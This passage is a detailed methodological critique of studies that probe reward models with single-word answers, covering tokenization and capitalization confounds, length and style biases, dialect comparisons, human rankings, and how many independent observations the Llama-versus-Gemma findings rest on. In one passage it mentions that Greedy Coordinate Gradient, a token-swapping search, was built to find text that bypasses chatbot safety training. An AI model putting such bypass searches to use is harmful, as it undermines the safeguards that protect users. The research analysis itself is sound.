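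A likely reason is that the standard chat templates for Llama and Gemma strip spaces from both ends of an answer when they wrap it in markers for the model. If the researchers' code used these templates, the model received the same text for both copies. The tokenizer would then have split any word that is a single token only with a leading space into several tokens, even in a search of single tokens.

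Capitals matter more, and their effect differs between words. In the "freedom" model, an initial capital raises the score of "love" by 0.39 points and that of "opportunity" by 0.23, but lowers that of "freedom" by 0.09. "Freedom" leads "love" by 1.08 points in lower case and by 0.59 with an initial capital, which correspond to predicted preferences of 75% and 64%. At least for this pair, the model looks more inclined towards agency in an analysis of lower-case words than in one of capitalized words.

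Using every spelling also gives common words more weight in a category, because they tend to have more single-token spellings. Averaging the spellings of each word first would prevent this, and Christian and colleagues did so in 2026 when they compared "Freedom" with "Love" across model sizes.

A word's rank also depends on which other tokens are in the ranking. Rank 10,000 is in the top 8% of Llama's vocabulary and the top 4% of Gemma's. Converting ranks to percentiles does not fully solve this. Suppose two models order all English tokens identically and score all other tokens lower, and both place word A above 80% of English tokens and word B above 60%. If half of the first model's vocabulary is English, A is at the 90th percentile and B at the 80th. If only a quarter of the second model's vocabulary is English, A is at the 95th and B at the 90th. The gap between A and B is half as large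 in the second model, even though the two models agree completely about English.

Ranking only shared tokens avoids this, as does ranking only the dictionary words. The 2026 study seems to do the latter in its main analysis, where it scored no other tokens. But in a ranking of only Big Two words, agency words can rise only if communion words fall, so finding that Llama models rank agency higher is largely the same as finding that they rank communion lower.

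### What the base models would answer

The researchers used log-probabilities to trace the pattern back to the base models. They gave all 54 questions to instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B and recorded the log-probability of each of the 82 shared nouns. For each question, they calculated the median rank of the agency nouns and the communion nouns separately.

The result matched the pattern in the reward models, including the reversal under negative questions. The F statistic, which compares the variation an effect explains with the variation left over, was 58.3 for the interaction of category, base model and framing, and 43.2 in the pretrained versions of the same models. Both values are highly significant, but each data point in these tests is a wording of the question, so they measure consistency across wordings rather than across words.

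A second analysis covered all shared tokens and treated the difference between the two models' log probabilities as a reward. The RLHF formula calculates a trained model's probabilities from a base model's probabilities and a reward, and it can also be solved for the reward. If p is Gemma's probability for an answer and q is Llama's, then log q − log p is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, up to a scale factor and an additive constant.

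This log ratio can be large even for junk tokens that neither model would ever produce. Christian and colleagues therefore used the same weighted score as in their authority experiment, which they call the mixture-weighted log ratio:

$$\text{MWLR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

The score is positive when Llama favours the token and negative when Gemma does. The weight removes the junk tokens, but it makes the score depend heavily on how likely a word is. In this invented example, Llama is twice as likely as Gemma to give either word.

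| Word | p (Gemma) | q (Llama) | log q − log p | MWLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely answer | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.693 | 0.208 |
| Unlikely answer | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | 0.693 | 0.000208 |

The first word is a thousand times more likely than the second in both models, so its MWLR is a thousand times larger. MWLR is useful for finding the answers that most distinguish two chatbots, but less useful for lexicons, because one or two likely words can determine a category's average while the rest contribute almost nothing.

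The published scores for "love" vary widely with capitalization and spacing. "Love" scores −0.386, the same word with a space in front scores −0.001, and lower-case "love" scores −0.00065. The models seldom start an answer with either of the last two forms. The analysis of the 82 nouns nevertheless used lower-case forms and gave these unlikely spellings full weight in its ranking. Repeating it with capitalized nouns would bring it closer to what the models output.

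Leading spaces matter for log-probabilities, even though reward models mostly ignore them. Whether a word should start with a space depends on the prompt. In 2025, the prompt for pretrained models ended with a colon and no space, so a natural next token began with a space. Chat templates for Llama and Gemma end with a newline, after which a word normally has no leading space. A study that uses the same form for both kinds of model will measure an unnatural answer in one of them.

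The weighting also complicates the finding that the gap between "Freedom" and "Love" grows with model size. "Freedom" scores 0.504 when Llama 3.2 3B is compared with the smallest Gemma 2 model, 0.830 with the middle one and 1.294 with the largest. The Llama model is the same each time, so only Gemma's probability for "Freedom" changes. If Llama's probability were 30%, these scores would correspond to Gemma probabilities of about 1.2%, 0.12% and 0.005%.

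The last step raises the score by 0.46, although Gemma's probability falls by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Larger Gemma models might have stronger communal leanings, or they might concentrate their answers on one word, which makes every alternative rarer regardless of its meaning.

### Words hidden behind their first token

The comparison covers only the first token of each answer, and many tokens near the top of the published list are not whole words. The table gives the scores from the comparison of the two small models, with a guess at the word each token begins.

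| First token | MWLR | Possible word |
|---|---|---|
| Cur | 0.075 | Curiosity |
| Friend | 0.061 | Friendship |
| Har | 0.060 | Harmony |
| Lib | 0.041 | Liberty |
| Wis | 0.027 | Wisdom |

Tokenization differences may confound the positive scores, which seem to show that Llama favours these words. The 2025 lists of likely answers from Gemma models contain "Harmony" and "Wisdom" as whole tokens, along with the fragment "Curi". Gemma may therefore produce "Harmony" in one step where Llama starts with "Har", and the two may split "Curiosity" at different letters. This is an inference from the tables, and running both tokenizers on these words would test it.

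If the inference is right, the comparison can show a difference where none exists. For example, if both models answer "Harmony" 4% of the time, but Gemma starts an answer with "Har" only 0.01% of the time, "Har" gets an MWLR of 0.12 in Llama's favour, twice the published score. The whole word "Harmony" would drop out of the comparison if Llama had no matching token.

Two of the possible words, "Harmony" and "Friendship", belong to communion, while "Liberty" fits agency. Counting whole words could therefore widen or narrow the gap between the models. Christian and colleagues suggest that agency and communion may be among the largest differences between the two models, since "Freedom" and "Love" are at or near the ends of a list that was not limited to value words. However, the list includes only tokens that both models share, so it leaves out any answer that either model splits into several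 tokens.

Formatting can also hide a word, because a word that follows the pair of asterisks that opens bold text in Markdown is not counted. Those asterisks have the lowest score in the comparison of the small models, −0.506, so the small Gemma model evidently puts its answer in bold far more often than Llama does.

The probability of answering "Love" in either style is

$$P(\text{Love}) = P(\text{Love first}) + P(\text{bold first}) \times P(\text{Love} \mid \text{bold})$$

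Suppose the small Gemma model starts with "Love" 50% of the time and with bold text 40% of the time, and "Love" follows the asterisks in 90% of those cases. It answers "Love" 86% of the time, but a first-token comparison would include only 50%. A larger Gemma model that also answers "Love" 86% of the time but never uses bold would appear to have a much stronger preference. With a Llama probability of 30%, the score for "Love" would be −0.20 using the small Gemma model and −0.61 using the larger one, even though both give that answer equally often.

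The published scores show a similar pattern. Between the smallest and the middle Gemma model, the score for the asterisks shrinks in magnitude from −0.506 to −0.007, while the score for "Love" grows from −0.386 to −0.620. Some of the apparent growth in Gemma's preference for "Love" may therefore come from the larger model's plainer formatting. The score for "Love" is only slightly larger in the largest Gemma model, at −0.644.

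### Where a word ends

One remedy is to multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in a word, but Oh and Schuler (2024) prove in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* that this can give impossible results. In most vocabularies, the space between two words is part of the second word's first token, so whether a word has ended isn't determined until the model predicts the next token.

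Their proof uses a single extreme case. Suppose a model is certain that the next token is A, which begins with a space, and that the token after it is B, which does not. The word "A" then has a probability of 1, and the word "AB" has a probability of 1 × 1 = 1. These probabilities add up to 2, even though the next word cannot be both "A" and "AB".

"Mat" and "matron" make a less extreme example. After "I was a", "matron" is the more sensible continuation, but if the tokenizer splits it into "mat" and "ron", it can never be more probable than "mat". Oh and Schuler's correction moves the space to the end of the word:

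$$P_{corrected}(w) = P(w) \times \frac{P(\text{space after } w)}{P(\text{space before } w)}$$

Each term in the fraction is the probability that the next token starts with a space. Suppose "mat" has a probability of 2% and "ron" follows it 90% of the time, so "matron" has a probability of 1.8%. If the probability of a space is 100% before either word, 100% after "matron", and 10% after "mat", the corrected probabilities are 0.2% for "mat" and 1.8% for "matron".

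The correction can change research results. Oh and Schuler used GPT-2 models to predict how much readers slow down in sentences they at first misinterpret. The correction reduced the predicted slowdown on the two words after the point where the sentence becomes clear. In a second experiment, with another family of models and two collections of reading times, the corrected probabilities fit the data less well than the uncorrected ones. Pimentel and Meister, who proposed the same correction independently, found that it slightly improved the fit on the same two collections.

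Although Oh and Schuler studied reading, the same arithmetic applies to one-word answers. The probability of "Friend" includes the probability of answers that continue as "Friendship" or "Friendly". To isolate the word, a researcher should multiply by the probability that the answer stops there, whether with punctuation, a new line or the end-of-turn marker. Reward scores do not need this correction, because a reward model receives the finished response. For the same reason, a base model's log-probability for "Har" covers every answer that starts that way, while an exhaustive search of a reward model scores "Har" as a complete, meaningless answer.

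### Three kinds of length

"Length" can mean the number of letters in a word, the number of tokens in that word, or the number of tokens in the whole response. In the table, the tokenizer is assumed to split "togetherness" into two tokens.

| Response | Letters | Tokens per word | Tokens in the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| joy | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| understanding | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| togetherness | 12 | 2 | 2 |
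| joy with friends | 14 | 1 | 3 |

Searching over single tokens holds both tokens per word and response length at one, apart from possible effects of the chat templates, but it does not control the number of letters. The network receives only a number identifying each token, not its letters, so a direct effect of spelling length seems unlikely. But long words tend to be rarer and more formal, and the network can respond to those differences. If short words score higher, this may be another sign of the frequency effect.

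Scoring phrases lets the other two kinds of length vary again, along with punctuation and formatting. In 2025, Christian and colleagues searched for high-scoring answers of two and three tokens by starting from filler text and repeatedly swapping tokens to raise the score. They used the small Gemma reward model, whose highest-scoring single token, "LOVE", rose from 4.56 to 9.05 when bold markers were added. That gain of 4.5 points corresponds to a predicted preference of about 99% for the bold version, whereas the model's twenty highest-scoring single tokens are within 0.7 points of one another. Formatting can therefore affect the score far more than the choice between two pleasant words.

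The same markers appear in the best answers to the "worst thing ever" question, next to "regret" and "despair". A bonus for bold text therefore seems to apply under both framings and would largely cancel in a comparison of "best" with "worst".

The 2026 study cites these searches as preliminary evidence that single-token findings extend to longer answers. The searches found "LOVE" again, but the one for two- and three-token answers used only one Gemma model, so it cannot show whether the difference between Gemma and Llama models persists in longer answers.

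Phrases also produce unexpected results that single tokens cannot. When the ten models scored the things, people and concepts from EloEverything, which average 2.1 words each, five ranked "Unconditional love" first. Two of the Llama models instead ranked "Sports bra" and "Gödel, Escher, Bach" first.

### Length and style in full answers

Reward models tend to favour long answers, though some recent ones have the opposite bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem, they had a language model write a concise correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a correct answer of about 477 words, nearly three times as long as the concise one. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is concise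 or long.

None of the five did. The oldest model chose at random between the concise correct answer and the incorrect one, but strongly preferred the correct answer when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, picked the correct answer less often when it was long.

Fein and colleagues removed much of the length bias without retraining. They averaged a model's internal vectors for long answers and for short ones, took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents length, and removed each vector's component along that direction. On a broader benchmark, this reduced the correlation between the oldest model's scores and answer length from 0.61 to 0.07.

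They also found a response to style, meaning how closely an answer resembles the writing of a particular language model. They first computed how probable an answer is under language model m, and then subtracted the typical value for other language models:

$$\Delta s_m = \frac{\log P_m(\text{answer})}{\text{bytes in answer}} - \operatorname*{median}_{k \neq m} \frac{\log P_k(\text{answer})}{\text{bytes in answer}}$$

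Bytes are units of stored text, about one per English letter. Dividing an answer's log-probability by its length in bytes makes scores comparable across models with different tokenizers. If two models give the same 100-byte answer a log-probability of −50, but one splits it into 20 tokens and the other into 25, the averages per token are −2.5 and −2. The average per byte is −0.5 for both.

Across ten language models and 4,800 answers, the correlation between this measure and the reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, or roughly 1% of the variation in reward ranks. For individual language models, it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, or 4% to 16% of the variation.

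Sensitivity to style could affect the comparison of Llama and Gemma reward models. If a reward model prefers text that its own base model finds probable, its word ranking will partly reflect which words the base model finds probable. The average correlation is too small to suggest that this preference dominates the scoring of ordinary answers. It may have more influence on the scoring of one-word answers, which contain less evidence of quality. None of the five reward models has a Gemma base, so these results do not show whether Gemma and Llama reward models differ in their sensitivity to length or style.

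Spacing can affect how a reward model scores full answers. Researchers in MATS, an AI safety training programme, had a language model propose and refine possible biases in the reward model Skywork-V2-8B. They found that the reward model often wrongly favours responses with redundant spaces. The equal scores for words with and without a leading space therefore do not show that reward models ignore spacing in general.

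### When one correction shifts the problem

Penalizing length to correct one bias can create another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model against a reward model and subtracted points for every token in an answer. With the largest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. The confidence expressed in the model's answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Training without the penalty left both at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change, probably because expressing doubt takes extra tokens.

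Lamparth and colleagues also retested a published method that estimates the relation between length and reward across many prompts and subtracts it. When they pooled answers to different prompts, the method reduced the average size of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four newer reward models tended to score shorter answers higher after the correction, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before.

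Lexicon probes measure a reward model without training anything against it, so the first experiment is only a loose parallel. The retest applies more directly. A length correction fitted to a whole vocabulary, including code fragments and foreign words, may not remove the effect of length among 162 English nouns. Researchers need to check for a remaining length effect among those nouns, separately for each model and question.

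Restricting a probe to single-token words equalizes response length, but the remaining words are probably more common than the dropped ones, and common words tend to be more pleasant. If the restriction removes more words from one category than from the other, it can widen the imbalance in frequency or valence between the lists. Comparing the 82 shared nouns with the 80 others on frequency and valence would show whether this happened in the log-probability analysis.

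## Scoring words without context

A question gives a one-word answer some context. As a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", "freedom" means that freedom is the greatest thing ever. But the reply still lacks much of the context people use to judge an ordinary answer, such as whether "freedom" means a political right, release from prison or free time. A sentence can also negate a word or weigh it against another. "Freedom isn't worth losing your friends over" contains an agency word ("freedom") and a communion word ("friends"), and their separate scores do not show which one the sentence favours.

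A word scored alone also lacks a speaker and a purpose. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to accept a promotion that means moving away from elderly parents. One answer recommends the job and another recommends staying. A reward model's choice between them would reflect how it weighs achievement against family in that situation, but also how it responds to each answer's tone, reasoning and length. The scores it gives "success" and "family" as one-word answers do not determine that choice.

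### An unusual kind of input

Developers train reward models mostly on comparisons between full answers, so the training data constrain the scores of single words only indirectly. Two reward models can agree on nearly all of those comparisons and still rank words differently.

Where the preference data provide little guidance, a score depends more on what the base model learned before preference training. The gap between Llama and Gemma reward models may therefore be wider for single words than for full answers. In the 2026 experiments, the gap in word scores narrowed during training, so training on comparisons of full answers does affect word scores. But without a matching measurement on full answers, the size of the gap for them is unknown.

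Word rankings still bear some relation to how reward models judge full answers. In 2025, Christian and colleagues tried to predict how similarly two models rank tokens, using the models' base models, developers, sizes and positions on the RewardBench leaderboard, which scores models on choices between full answers. Closeness on the leaderboard was by far the best predictor, with a coefficient of 0.69, compared with 0.05 for sharing a base model. Together the two explained 80% of the variation, although this figure is inflated if the analysis included each model's perfect match with itself. Leaderboard position measures accuracy, so the result shows that word rankings carry some information about a model's general behaviour, but not that they reveal its values.

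### Dialect in single tokens and in full problems

*The Dialect Tax* (August 2026) tested whether ten reward models favour Standard American English over other dialects, mainly African American Vernacular English (AAVE). It measured each model with both isolated tokens and full problems. The models come from three developers, have 3 to 70 billion parameters, and are built on Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3.

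The isolated tokens came from collections of texts that exist in both a standard and a dialect version. Each token appears in only one version. Examples are "Calculate" and "regardless" from the standard texts and "wanna" and "lil" from the dialect texts. Each reward model scored every token as a complete answer to "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" The standard tokens averaged −4.74 and the dialect tokens −4.19, so the dialect tokens scored 0.55 higher on average.

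The study used 1,200 full reasoning problems, each written in both Standard American English and AAVE and paired with its correct answer. The average gap, standard minus AAVE, changed sign with the task: +0.43 for algorithms, +0.04 for mathematics, −0.08 for logic and −0.14 for planning. The gap for mathematics was not significant, and none exceeded a quarter of a standard deviation.

The table compares the two results for AAVE in each model. Negative numbers are in AAVE's favour. The token gaps are in standard deviations of each model's scores. The problem gaps, calculated from the published t statistics, are in standard deviations of each model's 1,200 differences.

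| Reward model | Isolated tokens | Full problems |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork Llama 3B | −0.25 | −0.02 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | −0.38 | −0.09 |
| Skywork Qwen 4B | −0.31 | +0.22 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | −0.40 | +0.42 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | −0.27 | −0.01 |
| QRM Llama 8B | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| QRM Gemma 27B | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| AI2 Llama 8B, pretrained base | −0.26 | +0.35 |
| AI2 Llama 8B, instruction-tuned base | −0.12 | −0.31 |
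| AI2 Llama 70B | −0.15 | +0.06 |

Of the ten models, Skywork Qwen 8B favours AAVE most strongly in isolated tokens and Standard American English most strongly in full problems. The rank correlation between the two sets of results is about −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. A model's result on tokens therefore did not predict its result on full problems.

The two measurements differ in more than context. The token comparison changes the answer and keeps the question the same, while the problem comparison, as the study's formula defines it, changes the question's dialect and keeps the answer the same. Training on pairs of answers to the same question leaves an arbitrary constant in the scores for each question, so the difference between a model's scores for two wordings of a problem need not reflect any preference. That difference also has no direct effect on a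 chatbot, which produces the answer but not the user's question. These constants may partly explain why the sign changes between tasks.

A cleaner test would keep the question fixed and write the answer in both dialects. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on paired texts in what they call White Mainstream English and African American Language. The models often scored the African American Language texts lower, and their agreement with human preferences was 4% lower on average for those texts. The scores for isolated tokens differed in the opposite direction, although the models and texts were not the same.

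### Is the token comparison itself confounded?

The token gap of −0.55 is an average across models with very different score scales. Their standard deviations range from 0.06 to 3.97, and the five Skywork models account for about four-fifths of the average. *The Dialect Tax* therefore also reports the gap in each model's own standard deviations. This gap averages −0.27 and is negative in all ten models once the dialects are combined, so the differing scales do not explain why the overall gap is negative. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a random dialect token would outscore a random standard token about 58% of the time.

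Pooling reverses the result for one dialect, Indian English. Nine of the ten models have an average gap of −0.12, but Skywork Gemma 27B's gap of +2.15 raises the overall average to +0.11, so the models seem to favour standard tokens. In standard deviations, the average gap is −0.03.

The mix of texts also affects the pooled figure. Tokens from MultiVALUE, a collection in which a program rewrites standard text by rule, score lowest on average. They make up 40% of the standard tokens but 29% of the dialect tokens. Averaging the gaps within the three collections gives about −0.46, so this imbalance accounts for around a sixth of the pooled gap.

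The kinds of tokens compared are a more serious problem. Words that appear in both versions, as most everyday words do, are excluded from the comparison, so the remaining tokens depend on the texts. The reasoning problems contain instructions such as "Calculate", which in any dialect is a poor answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. The other tokens may score higher merely because fewer of them are instructions.

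Some of the tokens counted as dialect do not belong to a dialect. *The Dialect Tax* mentions that a tokenizer might keep "building" whole but split "buildin'" into "build", "in" and an apostrophe. If "build" appears nowhere else in the standard texts, it counts as a dialect token, although it is a standard word. The tokens also come from seven tokenizers, including those of older models such as GPT-2 and BERT, so a reward model with a different vocabulary may have split some of them into several tokens.

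The study did not match the tokens for valence or frequency, and it scored them only as answers to a question about the greatest thing. A "worst thing" question would have shown whether the dialect tokens score higher as answers in general. The token result is therefore weak evidence that reward models favor dialect words, and better evidence that an average over isolated tokens can easily suggest a preference that does not appear in longer text.

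### Reading one character at a time

Tokenizers use more tokens per word for AAVE than for the matching standard text, and this difference could itself cause dialect gaps. *The Dialect Tax* tested this with nine instruction-tuned language models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. It made each model read the problems one character at a time, without changing the model's weights or vocabulary, so that the tokenizer no longer split the two dialects differently.

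The accuracy gap between the dialects widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. In 93% of the paired texts, the models were still less certain about the next token in the AAVE version. A simple classifier could still identify the dialect from a model's internal state, with above 99% accuracy using normal tokens and at least 86% using single characters.

How a tokenizer splits words at inference therefore does not explain most of the dialect gap. The experiment cannot rule out an effect of tokenization during training, since the models had learned from normal tokens, and it tested language models, not reward models. For lexicon probes, it suggests that making two models split words the same way would not necessarily remove a difference they learned from earlier training.

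### Comparing the rankings with people's

The 2025 EloEverything comparison is the closest thing to a human check on isolated words and short phrases. Christian and colleagues changed the question to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" and had the ten reward models score the website's items. On average, a model and the human ranking put roughly 65% of pairs in the same order (Kendall's τ = 0.29), compared with 50% by chance. Two reward models agree on roughly 78% of pairs (τ = 0.55). Individual models' τ with the human ranking ranged from 0.22 to 0.39.

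Where people and the models disagreed most, the models favoured words for feelings and inner life, such as "Hope", "Happiness" and "Imagination". People ranked "Universe" first and "Breathing" about 17th, while the models' average ranks for both were around 320. "Electronics" was 78th for people and 3,966th for the models. Christian and colleagues suggest that models which learn about value only from text may miss things that matter to people with bodies.

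The wording of the task could explain some of this. The website's question, "Which do you rank higher?", leaves the standard open, so a visitor may choose gravity over a pleasant feeling because life depends on gravity. Visitors could also ask for more context.

Noise in the human ranking lowers its agreement with any model. Some items appeared in more than 3,000 comparisons and others in only six. This noise does not affect the models' agreement with one another, and they also share base models and training data. The difference between 0.29 and 0.55 therefore exaggerates how far the models depart from human values, by an unknown amount.

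### Names of groups of people

Some of the widest gaps between the human and model rankings concern sex and identity. Out of some 7,500 items, "Human sexual activity" was 45th for people and 5,913th for the models, and "Black people" was about 203rd for people and 6,591st for the models. Names of groups also scored low under both "best" and "worst" questions in the vocabulary search. In the small Gemma model, "Jews", "Africans", "Asians" and "Hispanics" are among the tokens with the lowest sum of the two scores.

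Christian and colleagues suspect that the rejected answers in the training data cause this. They compare it with hate-speech detectors, which have wrongly flagged harmless text containing words such as "Muslim" for a similar reason. They also suggest that reward models may give low scores to words that are only sometimes offensive because that is safer without context.

Alternatively, the low scores may be a reasonable response to the questions. Calling an ethnic group the worst thing ever is hateful, and calling one the greatest thing ever is at least suspect. This would apply to any group, and the same list for the small Gemma model includes "Whites" and "Germans". "Republicans" and "Democrats" are near the bottom in some of the Llama models. These other low scores weaken the claim that the models devalue minorities in particular.

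A plural noun for people may also score low partly because it is an odd answer to a question about a thing. In two of the large Gemma models, the lowest tokens by the same measure also include "glanced", "corridors" and "counties".

These explanations predict different results for a question whose correct answer is the name of a group, such as "Who celebrates Passover?" If "Jews" scored below a wrong answer, the name itself would carry a penalty. If it scored well, the low scores would have come from the "best" and "worst" questions. The strongest claims about erasure are based on existing word scores, which cannot distinguish between these explanations.

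### The authors' reply: longer strings

Christian and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 study that short responses limit what a researcher can ask, but say that their 2025 searches for longer high-scoring answers show the same qualitative patterns.

These searches used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a token-swapping method that other researchers had developed to find text that bypasses a chatbot's safety training. For the longer strings, Christian and colleagues dropped "in one word" from the question.

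Some patterns recur. Program code scores lowest under both questions, and a string containing "authentic Love" scores highest for the best thing ever, at 9.68. Noncommittal answers also score well. A search that started from a statement that there is no objectively best thing reached 9.34 with a string built around the word "subjective". Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the "authentic Love" string would beat this one in only about 59% of comparisons. For the worst thing ever, a search that started from filler text ended with a string that contained "Never measurable, debated" and named no bad thing.

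The searches provide weak support for the agency and communion result. They include no comparison with Llama models and no category averages, and they look only for extremes. The winning strings are ungrammatical mixtures of praise, punctuation and formatting that few chatbots would write, so they reveal little about how the model ranks sensible answers. In 2025, the researchers described the searches as a proof of concept and noted that they had not formally tested the framing effects on longer text.

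### Do measurements of a model predict what it does?

Christian and colleagues also argue in their 2026 study that the bias affects chatbots, because training pushes a language model towards the highest-scoring tokens, and these differ between Llama and Gemma reward models. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training chatbots with the reward models. They do cite concurrent work by Murthy and colleagues, who followed value trade-offs in language models through RLHF and also found that the gaps between base models were largest at the start and narrowed without closing.

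Research on word embeddings gives reason not to take this step for granted. Many studies had assumed that an embedding with a high bias score on WEAT, the word association test, would produce a biased application. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. One of their applications works out whom a pronoun refers to, and may make more errors when "she" refers to a farmer than when "he" does. The others detect hate speech in English and Spanish tweets.

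Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained word embeddings, then made them more or less biased, either by removing selected sentences from the training text or by moving word vectors closer together or further apart. After each change, they measured WEAT, retrained the application that used the embeddings, and compared its errors for different groups. A few combinations of task, language and method showed a moderately high correlation between WEAT and the application's bias, but most showed no correlation or a negative one. They therefore recommend measuring bias in the application itself.

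A lexicon probe is more directly linked to the finished chatbot than WEAT is to an application. The probe measures the reward score, which RLHF uses, whereas WEAT measures distances between vectors, which an application may never use. The probe still differs from RLHF in its inputs, because it uses scores for single words rather than full answers.

The same experiment would work for reward models. Researchers could train several versions of a reward model that differ in how strongly they favor agency or communion in the word test, then check whether their choices between full answers differ in the same way.

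### What is known about opinions in longer answers

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) came closer to measuring opinions directly by having seven reward models score the answer options to 493 Pew Research Center survey questions. Each option comes with a question and states a position, though it is still much shorter than a chatbot's usual answer.

Elle converted a reward model's scores for a question's options into percentages, using the same exponential formula as in Bradley-Terry. A model was better aligned with a demographic group when these percentages were closer to the group's actual answers. Alignment depended mainly on the model, but the ranking of 60 groups by alignment was fairly consistent across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Alignment was highest with people from the American South and people with less formal education.

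The conversion brings back the problem of score scales. If a model scores two options at 1 and 0, the formula gives 73% and 27%. If a second model ranks them the same way but with a gap a tenth as large, the formula gives 52% and 48%. If people split 60 to 40 in favor of the first option, the second model looks better aligned, although both models rank the options the same way. Some differences in alignment between models may therefore reflect how widely their scores spread.

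A model whose scores barely distinguish the options could also affect the ranking of groups, because it gives nearly equal percentages, which match groups with divided opinions better than groups that mostly agree. The models did match people with more extreme political ideologies poorly, which is consistent with this explanation. Comparing the results with those of a model that scores every option equally would show how much of the ranking comes from this effect.

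Elle also tested stereotypes with sentences. In one test, models read a description of a person and chose between a continuation that fit a stereotype, one that contradicted it, and an unrelated sentence. Two models mostly chose the stereotype. Three chose the unrelated sentence about as often as each of the other two options, so they evidently could not do the task well enough for their choices to count as opinions. Telling the models which demographic group to answer for had little effect on their survey answers, and usually did not bring them closer to that group's answers.

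None of the seven models is among the ten in the agency and communion study, and Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024. The survey does include questions about personal relationships, so researchers could select questions that set relationships against individual success and score their options with matched Llama and Gemma reward models. This would test the claim about agency and communion on stated positions instead of single words.

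## How many independent observations there are

A lexicon probe samples words, prompts and models. The 2026 agency and communion study scored 162 nouns with ten reward models under 54 prompts, which makes 87,480 scores. That total is a poor guide to how far the result generalizes, because the scores come from only ten models, just as a survey of ten people has only ten respondents however many questions each one answers.

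### Ten reward models, five base models

The ten reward models are built on only five base models. The ranks below are from the RewardBench leaderboard in January 2025, and some developers are listed by account name.

| Base model | Reward models | Developers | Leaderboard ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 3 | nicolinho, Skywork (two) | 2, 3, 5 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 1 | Ray2333 | 31 |
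| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | Skywork, nicolinho, LxzGordon | 10, 11, 12 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 2 | Ray2333, RLHFlow | 17, 20 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 1 | Ray2333 | 19 |

If reward models inherit their preferences from the base model, three reward models built on the same Gemma network are closer to one observation than to three. Two of them are successive versions of one Skywork model. Christian and colleagues mention that Ray2333 also used Skywork's comparisons, so at least five of the ten models got some of their training data from the same source.

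Family is also confounded with size. The Gemma models average about 21 billion parameters and the Llama models about 7 billion, and no Llama model has more than 8 billion. If large models tended to favour communion words, the effect would therefore look much like a preference specific to Gemma models.

The same-data training runs are a good answer to the objection that model size explains the gap, because their Gemma model is smaller than their Llama model. If size alone made models communal, the gap should have reversed, but it kept its direction. The runs cannot show how much other Gemma and Llama networks vary, because they start from only one network of each family.

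### What the similarity regression shows

The 2025 similarity regression by Christian and colleagues seems to count against an inherited bias. Its data were a ten-by-ten table of Kendall's τ. Base family, developer, size and leaderboard closeness each significantly predicted the table's entries on their own. When all four were in the regression, leaderboard closeness accounted for almost all the explained variance, and base family fell short of the usual significance threshold (p < 0.10).

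In the final regression (R² = 0.80), the coefficient for sharing a base family is 0.05, which means that two reward models from the same family put about 2.5 more of every hundred token pairs in the same order than two from different families. In 2026, however, Christian and colleagues attributed over a quarter of the variance to base model in the same kind of analysis (R² = 0.27).

The two results are compatible if 0.27 is the figure for base family alone, which seems likely. The leaderboard nearly sorts the models by family, with three Gemma models at the top, then all six Llama models, then the last Gemma model. When predictors overlap this much, a regression attributes most of what they jointly explain to the stronger one. The small coefficient also does not show that the base model hardly matters. Leaderboard rank is partly a result of the choice of base model and does not cause a model's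 scores, so controlling for rank can hide the base model's effect on those scores.

There may be a more basic problem with the table's diagonal, where each model meets itself and τ is 1. The formula for leaderboard closeness is

$$\text{closeness}_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + |\text{rank}_i - \text{rank}_j|}$$

Closeness in leaderboard rank equals 1 on the diagonal, where each model is compared with itself, and averages only 0.15 for pairs of different models. If every pair of different models agreed equally, leaderboard rank would be uninformative, but with the diagonal included, closeness would still give an R² of 0.80 and shared base family would give 0.10. The match with the published 0.80 does not prove that the analysis included the diagonal, but anyone citing either published figure should check whether it did.

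The same caution applies to the significance levels. Ten models form 45 pairs, and each model is in nine of them, so one unusual model affects nine data points. The regression also covers the whole vocabulary, including code fragments, so a difference confined to agency and communion words would barely affect the result.

### Twenty-seven wordings of one question

The 27 positive prompts are all the combinations of three adjectives, three scopes and three ways of requesting one word, and the 27 negative prompts have the same structure. The 54 prompts therefore amount to two questions, each in 27 wordings.

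If the results from any two of n wordings have a correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as the average of this many independent results:

$$n_{eff} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation is 0.9, the effective number of independent observations from 27 wordings is 1.1. It would still be 1.1 with a thousand wordings. The real correlation may be lower, but scores for "best" and "greatest" were highly correlated in the 2025 data. Even at a correlation of 0.5, the effective number for 27 wordings would be only 1.9.

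A result that holds for all 27 might not hold for other questions about values, such as "What should people teach their children?" or "What is worth making sacrifices for?"

The test of the base models' log-probabilities has the same limitation, since its 216 data points come from just two models and two categories across 54 wordings.

### What the small p-values count

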